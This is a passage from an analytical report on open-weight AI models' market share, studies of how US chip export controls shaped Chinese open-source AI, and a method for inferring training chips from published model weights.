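The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle concedes this in an interview with Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, and adds that companies build whole systems around one closed model. The estimate assumes that the open model would need the same number of tokens for the same job, though models differ widely in how many tokens they produce. It also assumes that prices would stay the same if most of the market moved at once, but the companies that host open models would need far more chips to serve the new customers, and chips have been scarce.

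Nagle and Yue regard their estimate as conservative because OpenRouter attracts people who like trying different models. That is a fair point about the share of tokens, but it doesn't answer the other objections. The $24.8 billion is best read as what users pay for everything the tests don't measure, plus an unknown amount they spend out of habit or ignorance. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

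A second calculation in the same paper gets less attention. Without open models, their users would have had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, which would have cost them between $350 million and $1.23 billion across the market in 2025. This is a better measure of what open models were saving people at the time, and it is at most a twentieth of the headline figure. The estimate leaves out models that people run on their own machines, derivative models, and what other developers learned from the published weights.

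Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found similar results in records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of equal measured ability, but their share of tokens never reached 30%. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to both open and closed models.

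### Open models overtook closed ones on the routers in 2026

In December 2025 it was unclear whether open models' share of usage on OpenRouter was rising or falling. Demirer and colleagues found that it had fallen since August. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) put it at about a third by late 2025 and described steady growth. OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, jointly produced the latter study.

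JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* found that monthly traffic on OpenRouter grew about eighteenfold in the eleven months after September 2025. Chinese models took the lead around 19 March 2026, kept it, and had nearly two-thirds of the tokens in July. Free models explain little of this, since free Chinese models made up only about 10% of the traffic. Chinese models are not all open, but in a 2026 snapshot by the venture investor Tunguz, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed.

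Chinese models still led American ones on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026. The platform handled 210 trillion tokens that week, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of them, including 65 trillion by a version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and the three American models processed 19 trillion.

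Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and reports spending as well as tokens. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, open-weight models processed 7% of the gateway's tokens at the end of 2025 and more than 71% in September 2026. The figures for the months between come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*, and from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

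| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of an open token, relative to a closed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | at most 10% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 18% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 13% |
| September | 71% | 23% | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In September, spending per percentage point of tokens was 23/71 ≈ 0.32 points for open models and 77/29 ≈ 2.66 points for closed models, about eight times as much.

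Open models were already about this cheap in 2025, when few people used them, so price alone can't explain the shift, but better models probably can. In *Model release exhaustion*, Tunguz calculated that the best open-weight model scored 47.5% as high as the frontier in the first thirteen weeks of the series and 70.9% in the last thirteen. That suggests many users in 2025 had good reasons to wait, and that not all the savings Nagle and Yue described were achievable.

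Customers still spent 77% of their money on closed models in September. They seem to send routine work to open models and pay several times more per token to use closed models for the rest. Vercel found that the move to DeepSeek in July was concentrated in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants.

### Why a router is not the market

Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter carried between 0.3% and 1.06% of the market in 2025, depending on the measure. Its share may be larger now. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that the company takes about 5% of what its customers spend. If the $140 million in the title is that fee, customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter. The market has also grown, so the present share is uncertain, but it is surely small.

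OpenRouter's customers are not a representative sample of AI users, which makes its small size a bigger problem. They chose a service designed to make switching between models easy. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud company, and none of that traffic passes through OpenRouter. JDN points out that OpenAI never led OpenRouter's monthly rankings, probably because OpenAI's customers use its own service.

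Vercel's customers also change models unusually fast. In November 2026, Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reported that three in four teams using a model had moved to another within a month of that model's peak. Anthropic's share of spending through Vercel had halved since December, to about 32%. But Demirer and colleagues found that most firms in their data used only one model in any given month. Similar shifts could take years at a bank, compared with nine months on a router.

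Routers also leave out consumer apps, where closed models lead. In December 2025, ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's had 451 million. Routers also don't count the open models that people run on their own computers, so their figures can miss use of both open and closed models. The 2026 data show that developers who can switch easily now use open models for most of their routine work, but they don't measure what share of the world's AI use is open.

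The token counts allow a rough estimate of chip use. If DeepSeek's leading version has the design published for V4.1-Flash, it uses 8 billion weights for each input token, or about 16 billion operations. Most tokens on OpenRouter are input. Processing 65 trillion input tokens would take about 10²⁴ operations, which 1,700 H100s at peak speed could perform in a week. Real systems run well below peak, so the most-used model on the largest router probably needs several thousand H100s, which is a small cluster.

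Those chips don't have to be in China either. American and European companies can host DeepSeek's weights on hardware that the controls don't restrict.

### What a download proves

Chinese models were ahead of American ones on Hugging Face in 2025. Stanford HAI found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63% of newly uploaded derivative models were built on Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives by the end of the year, the most of any family.

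Download counts are a reasonable sign of developers' interest, especially when one model family's count rises quickly relative to another's, but they are a poor measure of use. An automated test may download the same model every night, a hosting company can download it once and serve a million people, and some downloads never lead to any use. Hugging Face's count also misses downloads from other websites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which matters because China restricts access to Hugging Face.

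A derivative is stronger evidence, because somebody had to change the model and upload the result. But Luong's count includes adapters (small add-on sets of weights), merges of existing models and compressed copies that do the same thing in less memory. The total therefore overstates the number of inventions, and it doesn't measure how many people use the derivatives.

Individual cases are more informative. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small one for describing videos, which ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had made from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Shanghai AI Lab adapted an even smaller Qwen model to control robots. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Each organisation took a general model that someone else had paid to train and fitted it to a particular job, much as advocates of open models describe.

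It takes remarkably little compute to do this. Further training of a 7-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens of examples takes about

6 × 7 billion × 10 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or seven minutes on one H100 at peak speed.

### Progress at the frontier and the spread of models

Most of these records concern the spread of existing abilities. They contain much less evidence about who extends what AI can do, and the evidence on that question favours closed models. The leading AI results of 2026 in mathematics and theoretical computer science came from closed models, often unreleased, which their developers ran at great scale. Nobody outside those companies could have downloaded the models, so the results can't have depended directly on open weights.

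According to Luong, the American model with the most training compute in 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That was about 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the Chinese model with the most. Aubakirova and colleagues found that closed models still set the upper limit of performance and reliability.

Open models have contributed ideas to the frontier, but their number is easy to overstate. Luong credits DeepSeek with helping to popularize mixture-of-experts and step-by-step reasoning, which are now standard among leading developers. But the French company Mistral published a mixture-of-experts model before DeepSeek's best-known releases, and OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview four months before DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek mainly showed others how to use these techniques cheaply.

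The claim that open models drive innovation is therefore well supported if innovation means adapting AI to new uses, lowering its price and letting more people work on it. The claim is much weaker as an explanation of where the strongest abilities come from. Developers can only adapt models that someone has already trained, and in 2026 the most capable models to learn from were closed.

### The "Two Loops" argument

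Luong argues that for China, the spread and adaptation of AI models may matter more than the frontier. In what Luong calls the digital loop, Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge little, so many developers adopt their models, improve them and publish the results. In the physical loop, cheap open models make it easier for factories, logistics firms and robot makers to use AI in their daily operations. Each use yields data that nobody could collect from the internet, and these data improve the model, so it can take on more work and yield more data. Since neither loop depends on the most advanced chips, Luong concludes that even successful controls on training compute may leave China free to build a lasting advantage in industrial AI.

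The router and download figures support the claim that open models spread widely, and the 2026 data are much stronger than those Luong had in March. But the figures mostly show software developers around the world choosing cheap models, and they don't cover Chinese factories. Microsoft figures cited by Luong suggest that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though Microsoft's coverage of China is weaker.

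**Small models are enough for industrial work**, such as checking parts for scratches. This is the best-supported part of the argument. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models can do most of the routine steps in automated work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. Vercel's customers now send almost a third of their requests to models that classify, score or choose between options instead of writing text, which fits the argument.

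**Industrial use yields valuable data.** Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras linked by a 5G network helped AI improve quality checks. The factory cut its equipment repair rate by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that AI saved one factory money, but not that the advantage builds up across a country. For that, many companies would have to pool their data, and Luong reports serious obstacles. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in April 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered", and Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data. The government has set up a national register of public data. It also lets companies record data as an asset in their accounts, which rewards them for owning data and may make them less willing to share it.

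Training experiments support the idea that better data lead to better models. Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better methods in small training runs. But they used text, and nobody has measured whether data from factory cameras or robot arms improve models beyond the task that produced them. If the data help only with that task, China gets many small, separate gains, such as a better inspection system in each factory. Some Chinese robotics companies have published their training data, which foreign competitors can also use.

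Open weights are as available to a factory in Ohio as to one in Guangdong, so China's advantage would have to come from its number of factories, their sensors and networks, and government subsidies. China has all of these whether or not its laboratories publish their weights, though free models make them easier to exploit. So far the advantage hasn't shown up in sales of AI products or visits to them. Luong reports that in December 2025 American products led in chatbots, coding assistants, search, and image and video generation, with AI agents the main exception.

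Chip controls don't prevent companies from adapting and running small models, as the seven-minute calculation shows, but they can slow the arrival of better base models. At peak speed, the 757 H100s that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence would take nearly eight months to do the computation used to train Qwen3-Max, and probably between one and two years in practice. A factory whose needs are met by last year's small model would hardly be affected by the delay, and it could also start from an American model such as gpt-oss.

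The argument gives good reason to doubt that limiting advanced chips will keep AI out of Chinese industry, but much less reason to think the physical loop will make up for a shortage of chips at the frontier. Luong also leaves open whether China chose this strategy or settled for it because of the controls.

### Whether developers will keep publishing

All of this depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models, and some have stopped. The Batch's *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place, AI Saves Whales* (2026) reported that Alibaba had kept its most capable Qwen models closed since late 2025. These included Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max, which was then the highest-scoring Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' main index. Anyone could still download two smaller, weaker versions of Qwen3.6. Alibaba had begun charging for its coding tool at about the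 same time, and The Batch infers that the company now wants revenue from its best models more than it wants the widest possible use.

A company that publishes its model's weights competes with everyone who hosts the model, and customers pay the cheapest host. Chinese models account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter, but Yicai Global notes that their developers struggle to turn the traffic into income. Alibaba can at least earn money by renting computers to people who run Qwen. A start-up without a cloud business has fewer ways to recover the cost of training.

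Licences also limit the use of open models. The licence for DeepSeek-V3 restricted large-scale commercial use in December 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and Alibaba limited some Qwen 2.5 models to research. In 2025 both companies moved to licences that allow almost any use. Some new licences restrict large hosting firms, which would weaken the competition that makes open models cheap. Developers can change the terms with each new model.

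American developers have moved both toward and away from open release. Meta, whose Llama models many Chinese laboratories first built on, withheld the largest version of Llama 4 in 2025 and reportedly planned to keep its next flagship closed. Luong reports that one reason was concern that Chinese laboratories had used Llama to catch up. OpenAI released gpt-oss openly in August 2025, and Nvidia did the same with Nemotron 3 in March 2026. In China, Baidu, which had long defended closed models, changed its position and released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025.

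If more developers follow Alibaba and publish only their smaller models, factories and app developers will still get most of what they need, so the spread that Luong describes could continue. People who want an open model close to the frontier would depend on a few companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. If one or two of those companies also stopped publishing their largest models, open models could quickly fall further behind the frontier.

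## Before-and-after studies of China's response to the controls

Chinese laboratories have several reasons to publish their models' weights, and the chip controls may be one of them. If so, the United States has helped create the supply of free models that now weakens its own controls. Chinese open models multiplied after October 2022, but so did open models in many other countries once ChatGPT had appeared. To isolate a control's effect, a researcher has to compare the change in China with the change in a group that the control didn't affect.

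### Counting copies of code around four dates

The most direct attempt is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, by Wang Jin, Nadav Kunievsky, Bowen Lou and colleagues. They used records from GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A developer who wants to use or change a project there can copy it into a personal account, and this copy is called a fork. Jin and colleagues reasoned that when access to American technology becomes less certain, Chinese developers should turn to software they can run and alter themselves, so forks should rise.

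They counted forks in the five weeks on each side of four American measures:

| Date | Measure | What else fell in the ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act, which funds American chipmaking and research | The last eleven days also count as "before" for the next measure |
| 7 October 2022 | First chip controls | China's National Day holiday, in the week before |
| 17 October 2023 | Wider chip controls, covering the A800 and H800 | The same holiday, some weeks before |
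| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and 140 more listed organisations | Release of DeepSeek-V3, Christmas and New Year |

For a group of repositories g and a week t, counted from the date of the measure, they calculated

Δ(g, t) = mean of y(g, t) − mean of y(g, −1),

where y is the number of forks of one repository in one week and week −1 is the last week before the measure. They trimmed one percent of the observations, which keeps a few hugely popular projects from dominating the average. There are four groups: Chinese and American forks of repositories for large language models (LLMs), and Chinese and American forks of all other repositories. The comparison between countries is

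D(t) = Δ(China, LLM, t) − Δ(US, LLM, t),

and the full version subtracts the same difference for other software:

T(t) = D(t) − [Δ(China, other, t) − Δ(US, other, t)].

Subtracting the American figure removes the effect of worldwide surges of interest in language models, and subtracting the figure for other software does the same for anything that made Chinese developers busier in general.

Across the four events combined, forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one, a difference of 0.131. The gap was widest around the measures that directly limited access to chips. Jin and colleagues mostly write that the controls were "associated" with the shift, but they also make the stronger claim that it was a "broader consequence" of American policy.

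### What else could explain the forks

The country labels are weak. Jin and colleagues didn't know where the developers were, so they assigned every fork made up to and including hour 17 of the day to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's event records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they also include the whole working day in India and western Europe, and the morning in New York. The "American" hours include much less Chinese activity, since most people in China are asleep then. The study therefore comes closer to comparing the whole world with the American afternoon.

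The Chinese series covers 18 of the 24 hours, so a worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large in it as in the series covering the other six. The reported rise is twelve times as large, which the difference in hours can't explain by itself. But the extra increase could have come from India or Germany as easily as from China.

Holidays can also distort the results. If week −1 is the seven days before the October 2022 rule, it runs from 30 September to 6 October and falls almost entirely within China's National Day holiday. A return to normal work the following week would look like a response to the controls. After the December 2024 measure, Christmas and New Year would have held down the American series just as DeepSeek-V3 came out in the fourth week. DeepSeek had trained V3 over the preceding months, so its release can't have been a reaction to a rule from 2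 December, but the forks it attracted are still counted as part of the response. The comparison with other software removes these effects only if they changed forks of both kinds of repository by the same number, which is unlikely if language models were attracting most of the new interest.

A steady upward trend would also produce a rise. Suppose Chinese forks of language-model repositories were growing by 0.05 per repository every week for reasons unrelated to policy. The average over the five weeks after any date would then be 0.15 above the week before it, slightly more than the reported 0.143. Such a trend should also be visible in the weeks before each measure. A good check would be to repeat the calculation for dates on which nothing happened and see how often a gap of 0.131 appears.

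The effect is also small for any one project, at 0.143 extra forks a week, or about one every seven weeks. Across 10,000 repositories, though, it would come to 1,430 extra forks a week.

Even a clean result would measure something narrower than openness, because a fork shows only that somebody wanted to use or change some code. It doesn't show that a Chinese laboratory decided to publish a model, and a generative-AI project can be a tool for working with a closed model such as ChatGPT. Laboratories also couldn't have run short of chips within five weeks, because they could buy the A800 and H800 for another year after the October 2022 rule. Those chips were so close to the ones they replaced that there was almost no demand for smuggling, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Any response that fast must have been to the announcement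 and to fears about what would follow.

### Research on efficiency

Jin and colleagues also looked for a shift in Chinese research towards methods that save computing power. They collected AI papers that researchers had posted online from 2022 to the end of 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as "quantization", "LoRA" and "speculative decoding". These terms sorted the papers into six topics: compressing models, cheaper fine-tuning, faster inference, cheaper training, saving memory, and running models on phones and other small devices. For each topic and quarter they calculated

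(China − US) − (China − US in the third quarter of 2022),

so a positive number means that the Chinese count has gained on the American one since the last quarter before the controls. (The caption to their chart puts the baseline in 2020, but the sample starts in 2022.)

China gained on the United States in research on compression, cheaper fine-tuning, faster inference and small devices, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a shift in emphasis. Their measure can't show such a shift because it compares the number of papers on each topic, not the topic's share of each country's research. Suppose each country started with 100 papers on compression, and Chinese AI research as a whole then doubled while American research grew by a fifth. If neither country changed its emphasis, China would have 200 compression papers and the United States 120, which the measure would count as a Chinese gain of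 80. According to the study's own figures, Chinese AI research did grow much faster than American research in these years.

Jin and colleagues make the problem worse by counting each author of a paper separately, so a paper by ten people in China adds ten to the count. They treat those ten as independent when calculating margins of error, which makes the margins too narrow. The four topics they single out mostly concern adapting and running models, and don't include cheaper training, the topic closest to what the controls were meant to restrict.

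### Chinese models in papers and patents

To follow the models after release, Jin and colleagues then searched papers for the names of five model families: Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Chinese and American researchers mentioned the Chinese models at broadly similar rates. In papers from 35 American and 11 Chinese corporate groups, each side mentioned its own country's models only slightly more often.

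American patents show almost the opposite. Applications and granted patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance departments and government customers make companies reluctant to name a Chinese model in a legal document, so American firms use Chinese models more than their patents reveal. That is plausible, but part of the gap may be due to timing. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so a company that started using DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and filed immediately would first have appeared in the records in the second half of 2026. Inventors may also name ChatGPT because it is the best-known example of a language model.

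A model's name in an abstract is also weak evidence, because researchers often mention a model only to compare their own with it. The study's GitHub data on how models spread have the same time-of-day problem. Forks of the main model repositories, such as those for R1 and Llama 3, grew at similar rates in both countries just after release, then kept growing for longer in the Chinese series. Jin and colleagues conclude that total adoption was much higher in China, but the Chinese series also had three times as many hours in which to collect forks.

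### Official releases and their descendants

Openness should matter most where outsiders improve the models a laboratory has published. Jin and colleagues measured these improvements using test results for 1,981 models of American or Chinese origin from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Laboratories had officially released 189 of these models, and other developers had made the remaining 1,792 from them. In every size class, the best derivative models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on tests of reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The advantage was largest for models with fewer than 10 billion weights and smaller for larger models.

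This supports the idea that other developers keep improving a small model after it is published. The comparison favours the derivatives, though, because it compares the best of many attempts with one or a few official models. Alibaba's 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 had 207 derivatives on the leaderboard. If all 207 were as good as the original and their scores differed only by luck, the expected top score would still be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The leaderboard's questions were also public, so developers could train on them.

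Meta's comparable 3-billion-weight Llama had only 55 derivatives, but its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 had 287, compared with 33 for the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2. Jin and colleagues assigned each derivative to the country of its base model, so a Llama that a team in Shenzhen adapted counts as American. None of these figures compares the periods before and after a control, so they are evidence about the effects of openness but not its causes.

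### How Chinese firms responded to earlier restrictions

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) reports more mixed results than Jin and colleagues suggest. They present their work as extending its finding that American restrictions pushed China to replace foreign technology. The earlier study used patent citations to measure how far the two countries' inventions draw on each other. Let a be the rate at which Chinese patents cite American ones relative to Chinese ones, and b the reverse. If both are 0, the two systems are separate, and if both are 1, inventors cite foreign and domestic work equally. The average of a and b measures integration, and the gap between them measures how much more one country depends on the other than the reverse. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, for example, integration is 0.4 and China is the more dependent side.

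By this measure the two countries became steadily more integrated from 2000 to 2021. China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009, a decade before the heaviest American restrictions, and then declined. Han and colleagues compared firms in sectors that the United States had sanctioned, mainly through the Entity List, with other firms before and after the sanctions. The sanctioned firms and their customers did worse and became more integrated with American technology. The sanctioned firms' suppliers became more productive and produced more high-quality inventions.

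Going without foreign technology also hurt Chinese firms. In sectors more separate from the United States, firms at first obtained more patents, but their productivity and market value fell after two to three years, according to SCCEI's *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation in China*, a Stanford summary of an earlier version of the research. All of these data end before the first chip controls.

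Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, have a better comparison group. In 2006 BIS drafted a list of 77 product categories with possible military uses and proposed to restrict their sale to China. After public comments it dropped 18 of them, and in 2007 it restricted the other 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, using the equation

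y = β × (imported restricted products) × (2007 or later) + firm effects + county-by-year effects + controls + error.

Here y is an outcome such as research spending, and β is the extra change at the restricted firms after 2007. The firm effects control for lasting differences between firms, and the county-by-year effects control for local booms and policies.

Affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and suppliers in other countries didn't make up the loss. Research spending at those firms rose by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled. BIS considered each product's military use, the size of American exports and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so the 18 products it dropped from the rule weren't a random sample. Firms that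 narrowly escaped a rule are still a far better comparison group for affected firms than American programmers are for Chinese programmers.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) gives a less encouraging picture of the firms themselves. It compared 149 firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. After listing, revenue fell by 58% and employment by 33%, and electronics and computer firms lost revenue faster than others. The firms' solvency didn't change significantly, but the sample includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after listing, so it leaves out any that went bankrupt sooner. The data also don't show whether a listed firm moved its business to a new company under another name.

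The evidence on innovation conflicts. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies in which listed firms did more research or filed more patents. In a worldwide patent database, however, listed firms produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they lost American co-inventors. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that after Washington tightened its technology restrictions, American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields relative to others. Chinese technology companies also filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because the American market had become less attractive to them.

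The studies probably disagree partly because they examine different kinds of restriction. The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, while the Entity List cuts a firm off from nearly all American technology and frightens its partners. The most consistent result is the gain to suppliers, which appears in both Han and colleagues' data and the 2007 study. For AI, the equivalent suppliers are Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes rising use of Chinese-made AI processors and a growing market share for Chinese makers of chip equipment. But it has no comparison group, and the Chinese government was heavily promoting its chip industry at the same time.

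These studies make it likely that the chip controls stimulated Chinese research and chipmaking, but they don't directly address whether the controls encouraged openness. A firm that loses a supplier has a reason to invent a replacement, but no obvious reason to give it away.

### Trends that began before 2022

China's technology was changing quickly before the controls, so a before-and-after comparison can easily credit them with changes already under way. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier scientific papers that used the same technical phrases. The share of linked phrases that came from papers produced in China rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the share from papers produced in the United States fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021, the year before the first chip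 controls. By 2025, Chinese papers also led in AI and semiconductors, though American papers still led narrowly in high-performance computing.

A shared phrase doesn't prove that an inventor read the paper. But the trend is so long and smooth that any study starting in 2022 needs to show a change in its slope, not just a rise.

The export controls may have strengthened DeepSeek's interest in efficiency, but that interest began earlier, at its parent company, High-Flyer. High-Flyer is a hedge fund that made its money from automated trading, a business in which firms spend heavily to make their computers faster. It owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, according to CSIS, which also judges that DeepSeek's gains were in line with existing trends in the cost of AI.

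### Induced openness or a strategy chosen anyway

Chinese government documents favoured openness well before the chip controls. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "Internet Plus" guidelines encouraging open and collaborative innovation. The national science plan from 2016 made technological self-reliance a priority. The Five-Year Plan that began in 2021 encouraged open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and datasets. Jin and colleagues, who collected these documents, acknowledge that both China and the United States had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls tightened.

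The documents show that the chip controls did not prompt the policy, but they don't rule out American pressure in general. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and the company lost access to parts of Google's Android system. Huawei reduced its dependence on Android with OpenHarmony, an open operating system that other firms could build on. The 2021 plan may therefore partly reflect Huawei's experience. The 2015 guidelines and the 2016 science plan predate that episode, but the guidelines concern internet innovation in general, not AI models, and Jin and colleagues draw on the science plan for its call for self-reliance, not openness.

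Later documents also give a reason for openness that has little to do with chips. Commey notes that the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in 2025, calls for cross-border open-source communities and help for developing countries. A government that wants foreign countries to build on Chinese technology would have reason to favour open models even if it could buy any chip.

Jin and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about chips and about foreign closed models makes a locally run model more valuable, but the two kinds of uncertainty should have opposite effects. An open model run locally needs chips in China, while a closed American model runs on chips in America, so a shortage of chips alone should make the foreign service more attractive to Chinese users. Open weights are valuable to them because they lack access to American services. For laboratories, a shortage of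 chips can be a reason to publish, because others then supply the chips to run the model. Export controls could therefore affect laboratories' decisions without much changing users' preferences, which are what forks measure.

Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations.

The fork study's four dates all mark American moves to restrict China or strengthen American industry, and none marks a loosening of the controls. If the controls cause openness, loosening them should reduce it. If developers also respond to announcements within five weeks, forks should have risen after the H20 ban of April 2025 and fallen after its reversal that summer and after the January 2026 decision to allow H200 sales. The H200 decision can test only the effect of an announcement, since no sales had followed by late February.

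If scarcity drives openness, Chinese laboratories with few chips should publish more of their best work than those with many. ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed, and Moonshot, which publishes its largest, may fit that pattern. But companies with many chips also tend to have large customer bases to protect, so a study would have to compare firms of similar size and business, or follow one firm as its supply of chips changed. Alibaba closed its strongest models while the controls were still in force, which is hard to reconcile with the scarcity explanation.

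Developers behind the frontier in other countries have also published their model weights. France's Mistral did so without facing any chip controls, and Meta did so for years with as many chips as it could afford. Both were trying to win users from OpenAI. If laboratories in this position generally publish their weights, most Chinese openness needs no special explanation, and the controls could account only for openness beyond what is usual for such laboratories.

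Board papers, investor presentations and interviews from before October 2022 could show whether a company had already planned to publish. These records would be the strongest evidence for any single company, but they are the hardest to get. Several of the most important Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, didn't exist until 2023, so they have no records from before the controls.

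## Evidence of which chips the open models were trained on

Export controls look futile if Chinese laboratories can build strong open models without restricted chips, but if the laboratories need those chips, the controls slow them down wherever the United States manages to enforce them. Some developers have named the chips they used, and since November 2026 outsiders have been able to partly check which chips were used by examining the published weights.

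### What developers have disclosed

The best-known account, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, states that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 is good evidence that a skilled team can work around slow links, but little evidence about whether it could do without Nvidia's chips.

The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on that cluster. Preparing the model for longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the last stages of training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. As DeepSeek pointed out, this leaves out earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure covers only V3, though commentators often quote it as the cost of R1, which needed a further round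 of reinforcement learning on top of V3.

The rule of six operations per weight per token offers a check on the disclosure. Only the weights that V3 uses for each token count, so the main run needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

One H800 running at peak speed on 16-bit numbers would take about 920,000 hours to do this. DeepSeek reported nearly three times as many hours, so its chips ran at about 35% of that peak. This is plausible because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so the chips reached only about 17% of their 8-bit peak. The size of the model, the amount of text, the number of chips and the length of the run are therefore consistent with one another. This check can't detect other runs that DeepSeek didn't mention.

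Moonshot also said that it used H800s for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Most developers disclose less. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) searched the model pages, code and papers of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for signs of the training chips, and found none for more than 40% of the models.

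Evidence of training on Chinese chips is thinner still. Zhipu was the only well-known laboratory whose own documents described training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Ríos and colleagues cite press reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, and that Alibaba combines Nvidia chips with its own. Such reports rarely give the share of each chip, so a "mix" could be nearly all Nvidia. Ríos and colleagues also cite a 2025 report that Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei hardware, and that the company went back to Nvidia after repeated failures. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, makes the strongest claim, saying it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed for AI work.

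### How starting weights record the chip

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. It describes a way to identify the chips a model was trained on using the random weights from which training starts, without relying on the developer's word.

These random numbers are predictable because a program computes them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Many laboratories use PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models, which can generate the numbers on the AI chip itself. It splits the job among thousands of threads, small tasks that run side by side on the chip's cores. Each thread fills a position in the table of weights, then skips past the positions that the other threads fill. The length of the skip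 depends on the number of threads, which depends on the number of cores.

Kasanmascheff retells DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 share it, the first one fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The worker produces the same numbers both times but puts them in different places.

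Core counts differ between Nvidia's chips. They appear in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, which also gives 2,048 threads per core for large tables:

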